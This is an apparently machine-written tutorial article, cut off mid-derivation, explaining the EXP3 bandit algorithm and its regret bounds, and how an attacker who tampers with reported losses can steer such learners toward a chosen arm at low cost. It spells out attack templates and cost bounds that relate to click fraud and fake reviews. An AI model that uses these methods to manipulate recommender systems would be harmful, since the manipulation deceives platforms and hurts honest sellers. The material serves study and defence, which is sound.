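# Steering EXP3 and other adversarial bandit algorithms toward a chosen arm despite their regret guarantees

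## The bandit problem, the EXP3 algorithm and the attacker

In each round of a multi-armed bandit problem, a decision-maker picks one of a fixed set of options and learns only how that option turned out. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because the standard example is a gambler repeatedly choosing which of several machines to play. Thompson took up the problem in 1933 because of clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient based on how earlier patients fared. Many of the uses are now online. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) lists ad placement, web page design and packet routing.

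EXP3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", is the classic algorithm for the version of the bandit problem with the fewest assumptions, where outcomes may follow no pattern and may even come from an opponent. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1995) introduced it in *Gambling in a rigged casino*, with a guarantee that limits how much worse it can do than the best single option. Ma and Zhou (2023) proved in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* that an attacker who can alter the feedback before it reaches the algorithm can still make EXP3, or any algorithm with a similar guarantee, pick the attacker's chosen option almost every time, with an amount of tampering per round that tends to zero.

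### A shop with two products

An online shop has one slot at the top of its home page and two products to put there, a kettle and a toaster. For each visitor, the shop's software picks one product and then records a loss between 0 and 1: 0 if the visitor buys the product, 0.5 if the visitor clicks on it without buying, and 1 if the visitor ignores it. The products are called arms, each visitor is a round, and the software is the learner. K is the number of arms (here 2), and T is the number of rounds. The environment is whatever produces the losses, here the visitors' tastes and moods. Many papers use rewards instead of losses, which is equivalent because a loss is 1 minus a reward.

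If the shop shows the kettle and the visitor ignores it, the shop doesn't find out whether that visitor would have bought the toaster. This partial feedback makes the problem hard. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) illustrates full feedback with an investor who puts a dollar into one stock each morning and can look up every other stock in the evening. The shop can't look up how the other product would have done, so it has to occasionally show the one that seems worse to find out whether it still is.

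A learner's success is usually measured by its regret, which is its expected total loss minus the total loss of the best single arm in hindsight. Suppose that a million visitors come, and that the total loss would have been 600,000 if all of them had been shown the kettle and 550,000 if all of them had been shown the toaster. If the learner's expected loss is 551,500, its regret is 1,500. A shop that switched between kettles and toasters with the seasons might have had a lower loss than either, but regret is measured only against single arms. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) therefore calls it "weak regret". The goal is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per visitor tends to zero. A learner that achieves this on every sequence of losses its guarantee covers is called a no-regret learner, even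 though its total regret may keep growing.

How small regret can be depends on what one assumes about the losses. In a stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed probability distribution and every loss is an independent draw from it. For example, the chance that a visitor would buy the kettle might be 40 per cent both this week and next year. In an adversarial bandit, each arm instead has an arbitrary list of losses between 0 and 1, one for each round. Despite the name, these losses may have ordinary causes, such as a cold spell or a rival's sale, and a guarantee that holds for all lists covers those cases too. Auer and his co-authors had packet routing in mind, where the delays on a route are unlikely to follow any stable distribution.

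When each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, regret (measured against the arm that is best on average) can be as low as order ln T, but in the more general adversarial case it is of order √T. Auer and colleagues attribute the gap to whether the distributions are fixed before T. The logarithmic results fix the distributions and then let T grow. An adversarial bound has to hold at each T against losses that may depend on that T, and for every T there are ordinary random rewards on which any learner suffers regret of order √(KT).

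### EXP3 step by step

EXP3 stores a positive weight for each arm, and all weights start at 1. Its only setting is the learning rate η (eta), a small positive number that controls how much one observation changes a weight. Each round has four steps.

1. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights. The results are the arms' probabilities.
2. Draw one arm at random with these probabilities and observe its loss.
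3. Estimate the loss of every arm. For the chosen arm the estimate is the observed loss divided by the probability that arm had of being chosen. For every other arm it is 0.
4. Multiply each arm's weight by exp(−η × estimate). An estimate of 0 leaves a weight as it was, so only the chosen arm's weight changes.

Step 3 assigns a loss of zero to every arm that wasn't tried, but its estimates are still correct on average. If an arm has probability p and loss ℓ, its estimate is ℓ/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages to p × ℓ/p = ℓ. If the shop shows the toaster to one visitor in ten, each loss the toaster incurs counts tenfold to make up for the nine visitors who didn't see it. Statisticians call this importance weighting, or inverse propensity scoring. It allows EXP3 to use an older algorithm, Hedge, which needs the losses of all arms in every round. Slivkins presents EXP3 as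 Hedge running on "fake costs", which are the estimates from step 3. A single estimate can still be far from the true loss. For example, an arm with a probability of 1 in 100 and a loss of 1 gets an estimate of 100 when it is chosen.

In a two-round example from the shop, η = 0.1 and both weights start at 1, so each product has probability 0.5. EXP3 draws the kettle, and the first visitor ignores it, a loss of 1. The estimated loss is 1/0.5 = 2, and the kettle's weight falls to exp(−0.2) = 0.819. For the second visitor, the kettle's probability is 0.819/1.819 = 0.450 and the toaster's is 0.550. EXP3 draws the toaster, and the visitor clicks without buying, a loss of 0.5. The estimated loss is 0.5/0.550 = 0.909, and the toaster's weight falls to exp(−0.0909) = 0.913.

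| Round | Probability of kettle | Probability of toaster | Product shown | Loss | Estimate | New weight of that product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | kettle | 1 | 2 | 0.819 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.550 | toaster | 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| 3 | 0.473 | 0.527 | | | | |

The kettle's probability rises slightly in the third round, even though the toaster had a smaller loss than the kettle did. With losses, weights never rise, and any loss above zero lowers the weight of the arm that incurred it, so the algorithm comes to favor the arm whose weight falls more slowly over many rounds. A given loss lowers an arm's weight more when the arm is less likely to be drawn, because the estimate divides the loss by that probability. If the kettle had been drawn again in the second round, with another loss of 1, the estimate would have been 1/0.450 = 2.22, larger than in the first round, and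 the kettle's probability would have dropped to 0.396.

The 2002 paper gives a slightly different form of EXP3, which uses rewards and, with a small probability, chooses an arm uniformly at random so that the learner cannot miss an arm that starts badly and improves later. Slivkins shows that the bound on expected regret holds without this extra exploration, because exponential weights never reach zero. Ma and Zhou analyse the form above, which uses losses and has no extra exploration.

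Random choice, however, is necessary. Suppose the shop follows a fixed rule, such as "show the product with the lower average loss so far, and the kettle if they are tied". Anyone who knows the rule can write a list of losses before the first visitor arrives, each time assigning 1 to the product the shop will show next and 0 to the other. The shop then loses 1 on every visitor. The list contains exactly T ones across the two products, so the better product has a total loss of at most T/2, and the shop's regret is at least T/2, or half a million for a million visitors. The same construction works against every deterministic learner. It fails against EXP3 because even someone who knows the code and the value of η has to fix each loss before the random draw. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe this as the learner's ability to "surprise" the adversary.

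### The regret bound and where it comes from

For every list of losses between 0 and 1, EXP3 with learning rate η has regret of at most

(ln K)/η + ηTK/2.

The proof follows the sum of all the weights, which starts at K. In each round this sum shrinks by a factor equal to the average of exp(−η × estimate) over the arms, each arm counting with its probability. Since exp(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2 for any x ≥ 0, the factor is at most

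1 − η × (average estimate) + (η²/2) × (average squared estimate).

The average estimate is p × ℓ/p = ℓ, where p is the probability of the chosen arm and ℓ is the loss the learner has just suffered. The average squared estimate is ℓ²/p, which is at most 1/p. Each loss therefore reduces the total weight by a fraction proportional to that loss, apart from a correction of at most η²/(2p).

The total weight cannot drop too far, however, because it always includes the weight of the best arm, and that weight ends at exp(−η × the best arm's total estimated loss). Taking logarithms, comparing the two ends and dividing by η gives

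learner's total loss − best arm's total estimated loss ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) × (sum of 1/p over the rounds).

The proof finishes by averaging over the learner's random draws. Importance weighting makes the best arm's estimated loss equal its true loss on average. The average of 1/p in each round is K, because each of the K arms is drawn with its own probability p and then contributes 1/p, adding 1 to the average. Over T rounds the last term becomes ηTK/2, which gives the bound.

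The first term is the price of starting in ignorance. The best arm begins with only one K-th of the total weight, and a small η makes the learner slow to shift weight towards it. The second is the price of noisy estimates, to which a large η overreacts. For the shop with its million visitors, η = 0.1 gives a bound of 7 + 100,000, and η = 0.00001 gives 69,315 + 10. The sum is smallest where the two terms are equal, at η = √(2 ln K/(TK)), here about 0.00083. Each term then comes to roughly 833, and the total is

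√(2TK ln K) ≈ 1,665.

That is 0.0017 per visitor on a scale from 0 to 1. With a hundred times as many visitors, the total would be ten times larger and the figure per visitor ten times smaller. The exponent of T in such a bound is the regret rate, α, which is 1/2 for well-tuned EXP3.

This tuning requires knowing T in advance. A shop that does not know how many visitors will come can shrink η over the rounds, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a regret bound of 2√(TK ln K) for this method, about 2,355 at a million visitors. Other published constants differ because the algorithms and proofs differ. The 2002 version of EXP3 has a bound of 2.63√(TK ln K), about 3,100. The 1995 paper had only reached a bound of order T^(2/3). The exponent of T cannot be reduced below 1/2, because for any learner there are reward distributions on which its regret is at least √(TK)/20. This lower bound is only 71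 for the shop, but it also grows with √T. Hedge, which sees all K losses each round, has regret of order √(T ln K), so seeing only one loss per round raises the bound by a factor of √K.

The figure of 1,665 is an average over the learner's own random draws. Single runs can be worse, and little can be proved about how much worse, because the estimates for rarely chosen arms vary so widely. A variant called Exp3.P, which adds a deliberate bias to the estimates, has a bound that holds with any desired probability. When it is tuned for 99 per cent confidence, its bound for the shop is about 16,800, ten times the average-case figure for EXP3.

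### Three parties who may stand behind a loss

So far, the list of losses was fixed before the first visitor came. This kind of environment is called oblivious, because nothing the shop does changes what the visitors will do. The visitors in the example might be oblivious if each came only once, never spoke to another and ignored what the shop had shown before.

Real customers often react to what they have been shown, and an environment whose losses depend on the learner's earlier choices is called adaptive. Slivkins mentions users who get used to a new page layout and come to dislike the old one, and a discount that brings in buyers who then recommend the product at full price. A month of kettles on the home page might similarly change how customers respond to the kettle. Regret is harder to interpret in this case because it compares the learner's losses with those the toaster would have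 had in a history where the shop mostly showed kettles. If the shop had shown toasters from the first day, the toaster's losses would have been different. Auer and colleagues found the definition "a bit strange" for this case. Even in an adaptive environment, both products' losses for the next visitor are set before the learner draws, so they can depend on past draws but not on the current one.

In *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*, Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2020) place the attacker between the environment and the learner. The learner commits to an arm, the environment produces that arm's true outcome, and the attacker sees both before passing the learner a value of its choice. They point out that this makes the attacker more powerful than an adaptive adversary. The attacker can respond to each draw even if the environment is oblivious.

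Ma and Zhou's attacker is like the kettle's manufacturer, who can tamper with the shop's records. For each visitor, the manufacturer sees which product the shop showed and what loss resulted. The manufacturer does not know future losses or what loss the other product would have produced, and need not know which algorithm the shop runs. The manufacturer does need to know the algorithm's regret rate α, or an upper bound on it, but this is publicly known for textbook methods.

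The manufacturer can change the loss to any value between 0 and 1 before it reaches the learner, but cannot alter the draw, the weights or the code. The limits on the loss also matter, because without them a single reported loss of a million could reduce the toaster's weight to almost zero.

The attacker, a kettle manufacturer, wants the shop's page to show its kettles, the target arm, to all but a vanishing share of visitors. Formally, the learner should choose the target arm in T − o(T) of the T rounds, where o(T) is any quantity that grows more slowly than T. Any effect on the shop's profits is incidental to this aim.

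The attack cost is the absolute difference between the true loss and the reported loss, summed over all rounds. If a visitor buys the toaster, a true loss of 0, and the manufacturer reports 1, that round adds 1 to the attack cost. In the second round of the worked example, the toaster had a true loss of 0.5. If the manufacturer had reported 1, adding 0.5 to the attack cost, the toaster's weight would have fallen to 0.834 instead of 0.913, and the kettle's probability for the third visitor would have been 0.495 instead of 0.473. An attack counts as low-cost here if its total cost is sublinear in the number of rounds, so that the average change per visitor tends to zero. Once the manufacturer alters a loss, the true losses differ from the ones the shop sees, and the regret on the two sets may differ too.

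The attacker's aim and the measure of attack cost both predate the work on adversarial bandits. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) used them against learners that assume fixed reward distributions, and showed that an attacker who lowers the rewards of every arm except the target can succeed with an attack cost that grows only logarithmically in T.

Fake reviews and click fraud prompted this research. A seller can write some of the ratings that a recommender system learns from. In click fraud, malware on many computers imitates people clicking on an advertisement or a search result, and the system that counts the clicks treats them as evidence that users like that advertisement or result. The model lets the attacker see the chosen arm because attackers can do so in both cases. For example, a program that loads the shop's home page can detect whether it shows a kettle or a toaster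 and decide whether to click based on that.

The model also fits these attacks loosely because its attacker can alter the loss in every round, while a network of infected computers controls only its own visits and a fake review appears alongside genuine ones. The attack cost measures how far the reported losses depart from the true ones, and leaves out the money the manufacturer pays for accounts, malware or reviewers. Ma and Zhou also mention a legal method, in which a seller gives out coupons for a product so that customers respond to it better than they otherwise would.

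## What a regret guarantee covers and what it leaves out

If the kettle manufacturer tampers with the shop's records, EXP3 can show kettles to almost every visitor while its regret stays within the bound of about 1,665, so the attack doesn't contradict the theorem. What a regret bound covers depends on whether regret is computed from the true losses or the ones the learner saw, whether the bound limits how often the learner chooses a given arm, and what the bound compares the learner with.

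### Observed regret and true regret

Suppose that every visitor would buy the toaster, a true loss of 0, and would click on the kettle without buying it, a true loss of 0.5. The manufacturer reports the kettle's losses unchanged and reports a loss of 1 whenever the shop shows the toaster. This is equivalent to using a table with a row for each visitor and a column for each product, and reporting the entry for the product that the shop showed each visitor. The kettle column contains the true losses, and every entry in the toaster column is 1. These entries are called template losses. The manufacturer can't fill in the kettle column in advance, but copying each kettle loss as it occurs has the same effect.

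The learner sees one entry in each row. It would see the same entries in an honest shop whose true losses were the ones in the table, so it behaves the same way in both shops. EXP3's regret bound holds for every list of losses between 0 and 1, including those in this table. Ma and Zhou build all their attacks on this equivalence between the two shops.

When an attacker changes the losses, regret can be computed on the changed losses (observed regret) or on the environment's own losses (true regret). The two are equal without an attacker, but under attack the regret guarantee bounds only the observed regret.

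In the manufacturer's table, the kettle is the better product, and each toaster the shop shows adds 0.5 to the observed regret. A bound of 1,665 therefore allows about 3,330 toasters on average, and the other 996,670 visitors see a kettle. If the learner reaches the bound, the totals for a million visitors are as follows.

| Losses used | Always kettle | Always toaster | Learner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
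| Reported | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 501,665 | 1,665 |
| True | 500,000 | 0 | 498,335 | 498,335 |

The learner satisfies its guarantee, but the shop loses almost half a million compared with showing only toasters. As the number of visitors grows, the share of toasters falls towards zero and the true regret per visitor approaches 0.5, so the true regret grows linearly. Ma and Zhou simulated this case, and EXP3 chose the target arm in about 985,000 of a million rounds, giving a true regret of about 492,500 and an observed regret of about 7,500. The observed regret is above the bound of 1,665, presumably because their EXP3 used a different learning rate from the one that gives that bound, but it is still less than 1 per cent of the number of rounds.

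The attack cost in the worked example is only 3,330, because it counts 1 for each toaster the shop shows and nothing for the kettles. This small attack can do so much damage because it affects the comparator far more than the learner's own total. Replacing reported losses with true ones changes the learner's total by at most the attack cost, here from 501,665 to 498,335. The same replacement lowers the toaster's total from a million to zero, and 996,670 of that difference adds nothing to the attack cost because it comes from visitors who never saw a toaster.

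Research on corrupted feedback measures regret on either the true losses or the corrupted ones, often under the same name. In *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020), the learner sees only the corrupted loss but suffers the true one, and regret counts the true losses. *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022) instead defines regret on the corrupted losses. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) discusses both definitions and notes that EXP3 can keep regret of order √T on the corrupted rewards at any level of corruption.

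A bound on observed regret does imply a bound on true regret, as the 2022 paper points out, because true regret can exceed observed regret by at most twice the total corruption. But total corruption here is the largest change to any arm's loss in each round, summed over the rounds, including arms the learner didn't choose. In the manufacturer's table it is a million, one for every visitor, so the resulting bound is useless.

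Which regret matters to the shop depends on whether the interference changes sales or only the records. If the manufacturer pays for a coupon and more visitors buy kettles as a result, the lower loss the learner receives is the loss the shop actually incurs. Fake clicks and altered records don't change sales, so the shop still bears the true losses.

### How often the learner may choose a worse arm

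In a stochastic bandit, a bound on true regret also limits how often the learner chooses a worse arm. An arm's gap is the difference between its average loss and that of the best arm. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi write the regret as the sum, over all arms, of each arm's gap multiplied by the expected number of times the learner chooses it. If the kettle's average loss is 0.1 higher than the toaster's, showing the kettle adds 0.1 to the regret each time, and showing it to a million visitors adds 100,000. Because the gap is fixed, always choosing a worse arm makes the regret grow linearly. An attacker therefore cannot steer a learner toward a worse arm if the learner's true regret stays sublinear.

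In an adversarial bandit, the gap between the arms' losses may not be fixed, so a learner can stay within its regret bound without ever choosing the better arm. In an example from Ma and Zhou, one arm has a loss of 1 − 1/√T in every round and the other has a loss of 1. A learner that always chooses the worse arm has a regret of only √T. Over a million rounds, the better arm's loss is 0.999 and the regret is 1,000, which is less than the 1,665 that EXP3's bound allows. Over a hundred million rounds, the better arm's loss is 0.9999 and the regret is 10,000, against a bound of about 16,650.

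The example depends on a gap that shrinks as T grows, and there is no reason to expect that of the gap between two real products. For a fixed gap Δ between two arms, EXP3's bound rules out choosing the worse arm every time once ΔT is larger than 1.665√T, which happens after about 2.8/Δ² rounds. This takes 277 visitors with a gap of 0.1 and 2.8 million with a gap of 0.001. The table gives the limits for a shop with a million visitors and no attacker.

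| Gap between the two products | Most visitors who can see the worse one, on average |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,330 |
| 0.1 | 16,650 |
| 0.01 | 166,500 |
| 0.001 | no limit |

Which of two arms has the lower loss can also change over time. Suppose the kettle has a loss of 0 for the first 500,000 visitors and 1 for the rest, while the toaster's loss is always 0.4. The toaster is the better product in hindsight, with a total loss of 400,000 against the kettle's 500,000. A learner that shows kettles in the first half and toasters in the second has a total loss of only 200,000, so its regret is minus 200,000. It could show kettles to another 333,000 visitors in the second half, at an extra loss of 0.6 each, before its regret rose to zero, and it would then have shown the worse product to five visitors in six.

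Steering may even cause no regret at all. Ma and Zhou describe two products that both achieve the highest possible click-through rate. The shop's loss is the same whichever one it shows, so its true regret is zero. Ma and Zhou would expect a fair recommender system to show the two equally often. EXP3 does this if both losses are always 0, because its weights never change and each product keeps a probability of one half. But the equal split comes from the equal starting weights, and the regret bound would permit any other. A manufacturer who steers the shop to kettles takes nearly all the toaster's exposure without increasing the shop's loss. The toaster's maker is harmed, but the shop's regret doesn't include that harm, so a bound on true regret doesn't rule out this steering either.

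### When losses depend on earlier choices

Regret as defined so far is hard to interpret in an adaptive environment, where losses depend on the learner's earlier choices. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a different comparator for this case. Write ℓ_t(a_1, …, a_t) for the loss in round t when a_1, …, a_t are the arms chosen up to that round, and A_1, …, A_t for the learner's actual choices. Standard regret compares the learner's expected total loss with

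the smallest value, over single arms a, of the expected sum of ℓ_t(A_1, …, A_(t−1), a).

Here the environment reacts to the learner's actual history, and the comparator replaces only the current choice. Policy regret compares the learner's expected total loss with

the smallest value, over single arms a, of the sum of ℓ_t(a, …, a).

Policy regret compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had chosen a fixed arm a from the first round on. In an oblivious environment, this is the same as standard regret. Arora and colleagues show how far the two can diverge with the example of a learner that finds an arm to which the environment always responds by setting every loss in the next round to 1. If the learner keeps choosing that arm, its standard regret stops growing even though it loses 1 in every later round, because every other arm would also have had a loss of 1 in those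 rounds.

They also prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive environment. In the proof, the later losses depend only on the learner's first choice. In the shop example, suppose the first visitor's loss is 0 for either product. If the shop showed that visitor a kettle, all later visitors ignore both products. If it showed a toaster, all later visitors buy whatever they see. EXP3 starts with a probability of one half for each product, so its expected loss is about 500,000. A shop that always showed toasters would lose nothing, so EXP3's policy regret is also about 500,000. Its standard regret is zero, because the two products have the same loss for each visitor. The construction works against any learner, since at least one arm has a probability of 1/K or more of being the first choice.

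In this environment, the loss for the millionth visitor depends on what the shop showed the first one, and the learner cannot recover from a mistake it had no information to avoid. Arora and colleagues describe a less abrupt environment for EXP3, which copies EXP3's calculations and sets each arm's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 currently gives that arm. A favoured arm then has a high loss, the probabilities converge to equality, and a shop with two products loses about 0.5 per visitor. If the shop always showed kettles instead, the copied calculations would move probability away from the kettle, its loss would shrink, and the total loss would grow sublinearly. The losses in this environment also depend on the whole history.

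Matters improve if the environment's memory is short. An environment is m-memory-bounded if each loss depends only on the current choice and the m choices before it. Arora and colleagues adapt existing learners to this case by grouping the rounds into batches. The learner draws one arm at the start of a batch, shows it throughout, and updates its weights once at the end, using the average loss. Only the first m rounds of a batch still depend on the arm from the previous batch. In the remaining rounds, the losses are the same as if the learner had always chosen the current arm. For EXP3 with batches of suitable length, policy regret is at most

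(m + 1) × (7K ln K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

apart from smaller terms. For the shop this means batches of about 47 visitors and a bound of about 21,300 × (m + 1). If each visitor's reaction depends on the product that the previous visitor saw, the bound is roughly 42,700. If it depends on the last 46 products, the bound exceeds a million and is worthless for a shop of this size.

The exponent rises from 1/2 to 2/3 once the loss can depend on the previous arm as well as the current one. One example is a fixed penalty for each change of arm. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) showed that no learner can do better than order T^(2/3) in this case, up to logarithmic factors. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) determined the exact rate, which is slightly lower than simple batching achieves. The improvement comes from extra information in the losses observed just before and after a switch.

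Policy regret and standard regret can conflict, so policy regret is not simply a stricter version of standard regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) constructs an environment in which a learner cannot keep both low. If the learner's last two choices were the same, it gets a reward of 1/2 for repeating the arm and 1 for changing. If its last two choices differed, it gets 0 whatever it does. The best plan is to stay with one arm and get 1/2 each round. But the other arm would have given a reward of 1 in every round, so this plan has linear standard regret. Any learner with sublinear standard regret has to accept rewards close to zero.

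Replacing standard regret with policy regret would not protect the shop from the kettle manufacturer. Each entry in the manufacturer's table depends only on the visitor and the product, not on what the shop showed before, and the true losses don't depend on past choices either. Policy regret therefore equals standard regret on both sets of losses. It is at most 1,665 on the reported losses and at least 498,335 on the true ones.

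### What the standard guarantee does well

The bound applies widely as long as nobody alters the losses before they reach the learner. It needs no statistical assumptions, and Auer and colleagues prove it for every finite T with explicit constants, so a shop can calculate it in advance for the number of visitors it expects. It also covers losses set by a malicious party. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a casino owner who rigs every machine, round by round, but can't set all the gains to zero because the gamblers would leave. Nobody can guarantee a gambler a profit there, but EXP3 earns close to what the best single machine would have paid.

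Standard regret also has a clear meaning against some opponents who do react. Suppose the learner repeatedly plays a game in which its gain is its opponent's loss, without knowing the rules. The value of such a game is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee by choosing moves at random with the best probabilities. Whatever moves the opponent has made, some single arm would have earned at least this value per round against them, so a learner with low regret earns almost as much. Auer and colleagues prove that the shortfall per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. This argument depends on comparing the learner with a single arm played against the opponent's actual moves, the same comparison that makes standard regret hard to interpret in a shop whose customers react.

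The conflict between the two kinds of regret can disappear if the opponent has aims of its own. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues consider two players who both use stable no-regret learners, meaning that changing a few of the other player's recent moves has little effect on their choices. EXP3 is stable in this sense. Each player then has sublinear policy regret as well as sublinear standard regret. The environments with linear policy regret described above differ from such players because they react to the learner without trying to earn anything for themselves.

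No learner can detect the manufacturer's attack from the reported losses alone. The tampered shop, where the toaster is really the better product, produces the same reports as an honest shop where visitors click on kettles and ignore toasters. A learner that resisted the attack by still showing toasters to half the visitors would do the same in the honest shop and lose 250,000 there. EXP3's guarantee rules out that loss, so EXP3 must also follow the false reports in the tampered shop. A useful bound on true regret therefore requires either an assumed limit on the tampering or information besides the reported losses.

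## Estimating what it costs to steer a no-regret learner

An attacker can estimate the cost of steering in advance from the learner's regret bound. If every choice of a non-target arm adds at least a fixed amount to the observed regret, the learner can make such choices at most as many times as the bound divided by that amount. An attacker who leaves the target's loss unchanged incurs a cost only in those rounds. Ma and Zhou prove three versions of this estimate, which make different assumptions about the target's true losses.

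### The template losses an attacker can use

The attacker starts from a rule that assigns a template loss to every arm in every round. The rule may use the round number and the arm's own true loss in that round, since the attacker will know both if the learner chooses that arm. For example, the rule can assign the kettle its true loss and the toaster a loss of 1. It can't set the kettle's loss to 0.1 less than the toaster's true loss, because the attacker never learns how a visitor who saw the kettle would have responded to the toaster.

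The learner behaves the same in the tampered shop as in an honest shop whose true losses are the template losses, because it receives the same loss in both for whichever arm it draws. This holds for any learner that receives only the chosen arm's loss, however it calculates its weights.

The learner's guarantee limits its regret as measured on the tampered feedback. The attacker picks the template for that feedback so that the learner can keep this regret low only by choosing the target arm.

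### Why most of the changes cost nothing

In the earlier example, where the toaster's true loss is 0 and the kettle's is 0.5, the manufacturer alters the loss only for visitors who see a toaster. If the learner saw every arm's loss after each round, the manufacturer would have to alter the toaster's loss every time, at a total cost of a million.

Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, used an earlier form of this argument for several no-regret learners who play a game with one another while an outsider changes the payoffs. They note that the cost could include every altered entry in the payoff table, or only the entry that the players' choices select. They count only the selected entry, as Ma and Zhou do for bandits. If every altered entry counted, the manufacturer's attack would have a linear cost.

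Game theorists have studied a similar effect called k-implementation, where an outsider promises payments that make a particular combination of moves attractive to every player. A promise that applies only to moves nobody makes costs nothing. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) relates its work to this problem and cites the result that an outsider can bring about a combination of moves without actually paying only if that combination is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing only their own move.

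The manufacturer rarely has to alter the toaster's loss, because the learner soon stops choosing the toaster, but changing the kettle's loss would mean altering it in almost every round. Ma and Zhou therefore raise the loss of every arm except the target to the maximum and try to leave the target's loss unchanged.

### A target whose loss stays below the maximum

Suppose that the target's true loss is never above 1 − ρ, for some constant ρ (rho) greater than 0. For a kettle that every visitor clicks on without buying, ρ is 0.5. The attacker reports the target's loss unchanged and reports 1 for every other arm. Let N be the number of rounds in which the learner chooses an arm other than the target, and let MT^α be the learner's regret bound, where M is a constant that depends on the algorithm and the number of arms. Ma and Zhou's Theorem 4.3 then gives

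expected N ≤ MT^α/ρ, and expected attack cost ≤ MT^α/ρ.

The proof has four steps.

1. On the template losses, the target is the best single arm in hindsight, because its loss is at most 1 − ρ in each round and every other arm's loss is 1.
2. The observed regret is therefore the learner's expected total loss minus the target's total loss, both on the template. A round in which the learner chooses the target adds nothing to this difference. Any other round adds 1 minus the target's loss, which is at least ρ. The observed regret is thus at least ρ times the expected value of N.
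3. By the equivalence of the two shops, the observed regret is also at most MT^α. Dividing by ρ gives the limit on N.
4. The attacker changes nothing when the learner chooses the target and changes the loss by at most 1 otherwise. The expected attack cost therefore cannot exceed the expected value of N.

For tuned EXP3, MT^α is √(2TK ln K). With two products, a million visitors and ρ = 0.5, the theorem limits both the number of toasters shown and the attack cost to about 3,330, the same figure as earlier. If the target's loss could rise to 0.9, so that ρ = 0.1, both limits would be about 16,650.

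The limit on the number of toasters doesn't depend on how good the toaster is, because the shop never sees its true loss. Quality affects only what the manufacturer pays for each one, and a better rival costs more to suppress because its loss has to be raised further. Raising a true loss of 0 to 1 costs 1, while raising a true loss of 0.4 to 1 costs 0.6, which would reduce the total to about 2,000.

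Ma and Zhou remark that a learner with a lower regret bound takes less tampering to steer. The table applies their theorem to several regret bounds that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove, again for a million visitors and ρ = 0.5. UCB, a standard algorithm for stochastic bandits, chooses the arm whose average could plausibly be the best given the results so far.

| Learner | Regret bound | Limit on rounds with another arm |
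|---|---|---|
| UCB, 2 arms (exploration parameter 3) | 169 | 340 |
| EXP3, 2 arms, T known | 1,665 | 3,330 |
| EXP3, 2 arms, T unknown | 2,355 | 4,710 |
| Exp3.P, 2 arms | 7,760 | 15,520 |
| EXP3, 10 arms, T known | 6,790 | 13,570 |
| EXP3, 100 arms, T known | 30,350 | 60,700 |

The UCB row relies on the reported losses being constant, 0.5 for the kettle and 1 for the toaster, which satisfies the assumption of fixed distributions. UCB's regret is then logarithmic in T, and so is the attack cost. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* restricted its proof to learners with logarithmic regret "for simplicity", but noted that more general statements are possible for any sublinear regret.

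These figures are upper limits, so the table doesn't show that Exp3.P is harder to steer than EXP3. Its bound is larger partly because the proof has to cover unlucky runs. The limits apply to averages over the learner's random draws. Dividing Exp3.P's 99 per cent bound by ρ instead gives a limit for a single run, about 34,000 toasters.

### A target that may have the maximum loss

If every visitor ignores the kettle, its true loss is always 1. Reporting 1 for the toaster as well would make the two products look equally bad, so any split of visitors between them would have zero observed regret. The manufacturer therefore has to lower the kettle's reported loss and pay for this each time the shop shows the kettle.

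Lowering the target arm's loss by a fixed amount, such as 0.1, would work, but it would cost about 0.1 per visitor no matter how many visitors came. For the cost per visitor to tend to zero, the reduction has to shrink over time, but not too quickly. If the reductions over all T rounds added up to less than the regret bound, the learner could choose other arms in every round without exceeding the bound.

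Ma and Zhou's general attack uses a reduction that lies between these limits. In round t, the attacker reports

- 1, if the learner chose an arm other than the target;
- the smaller of the true loss and 1 − t^(α+ε−1), if the learner chose the target.

The attacker picks ε (epsilon) between 0 and 1 − α. The exponent α + ε − 1 is then negative, so the guaranteed gap between the target and the other arms, t^(α+ε−1), shrinks as t grows. The gaps up to round T add up to roughly T^(α+ε)/(α+ε), which grows faster than the regret bound because ε is above 0 and more slowly than T because ε is below 1 − α.

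For EXP3 with ε = 1/4, the gap is t^(−1/4), so the manufacturer caps the kettle's reported loss for visitor t at 1 − t^(−1/4). The cap is 0.5 for the 16th visitor, 0.9 for the 10,000th and about 0.968 for the millionth. If a visitor's true loss is already below the cap, the manufacturer doesn't change it.

The proof of the general result, Theorem 4.6, again relates the observed regret to the number of rounds with another arm. Each such round adds at least t^(α+ε−1) to the observed regret. Because the gap shrinks, it is never smaller than its final value, T^(α+ε−1). The observed regret is therefore at least T^(α+ε−1) times the expected value of N. It is also at most MT^α, and dividing gives

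expected N ≤ MT^(1−ε).

This is a shortcut. Ma and Zhou instead note that choosing other arms adds the least regret in the last rounds, where the gap is smallest, and they compare the sum of the gaps in those rounds with an integral. Their limit has an extra term of T^(1−α−ε)/(α+ε), which is only 42 rounds in the shop with ε = 1/4.

The attack cost has two parts. A round with another arm costs at most 1, which adds up to at most MT^(1−ε). A round with the target costs at most t^(α+ε−1), and the sum of these amounts over all rounds is at most T^(α+ε)/(α+ε). Together,

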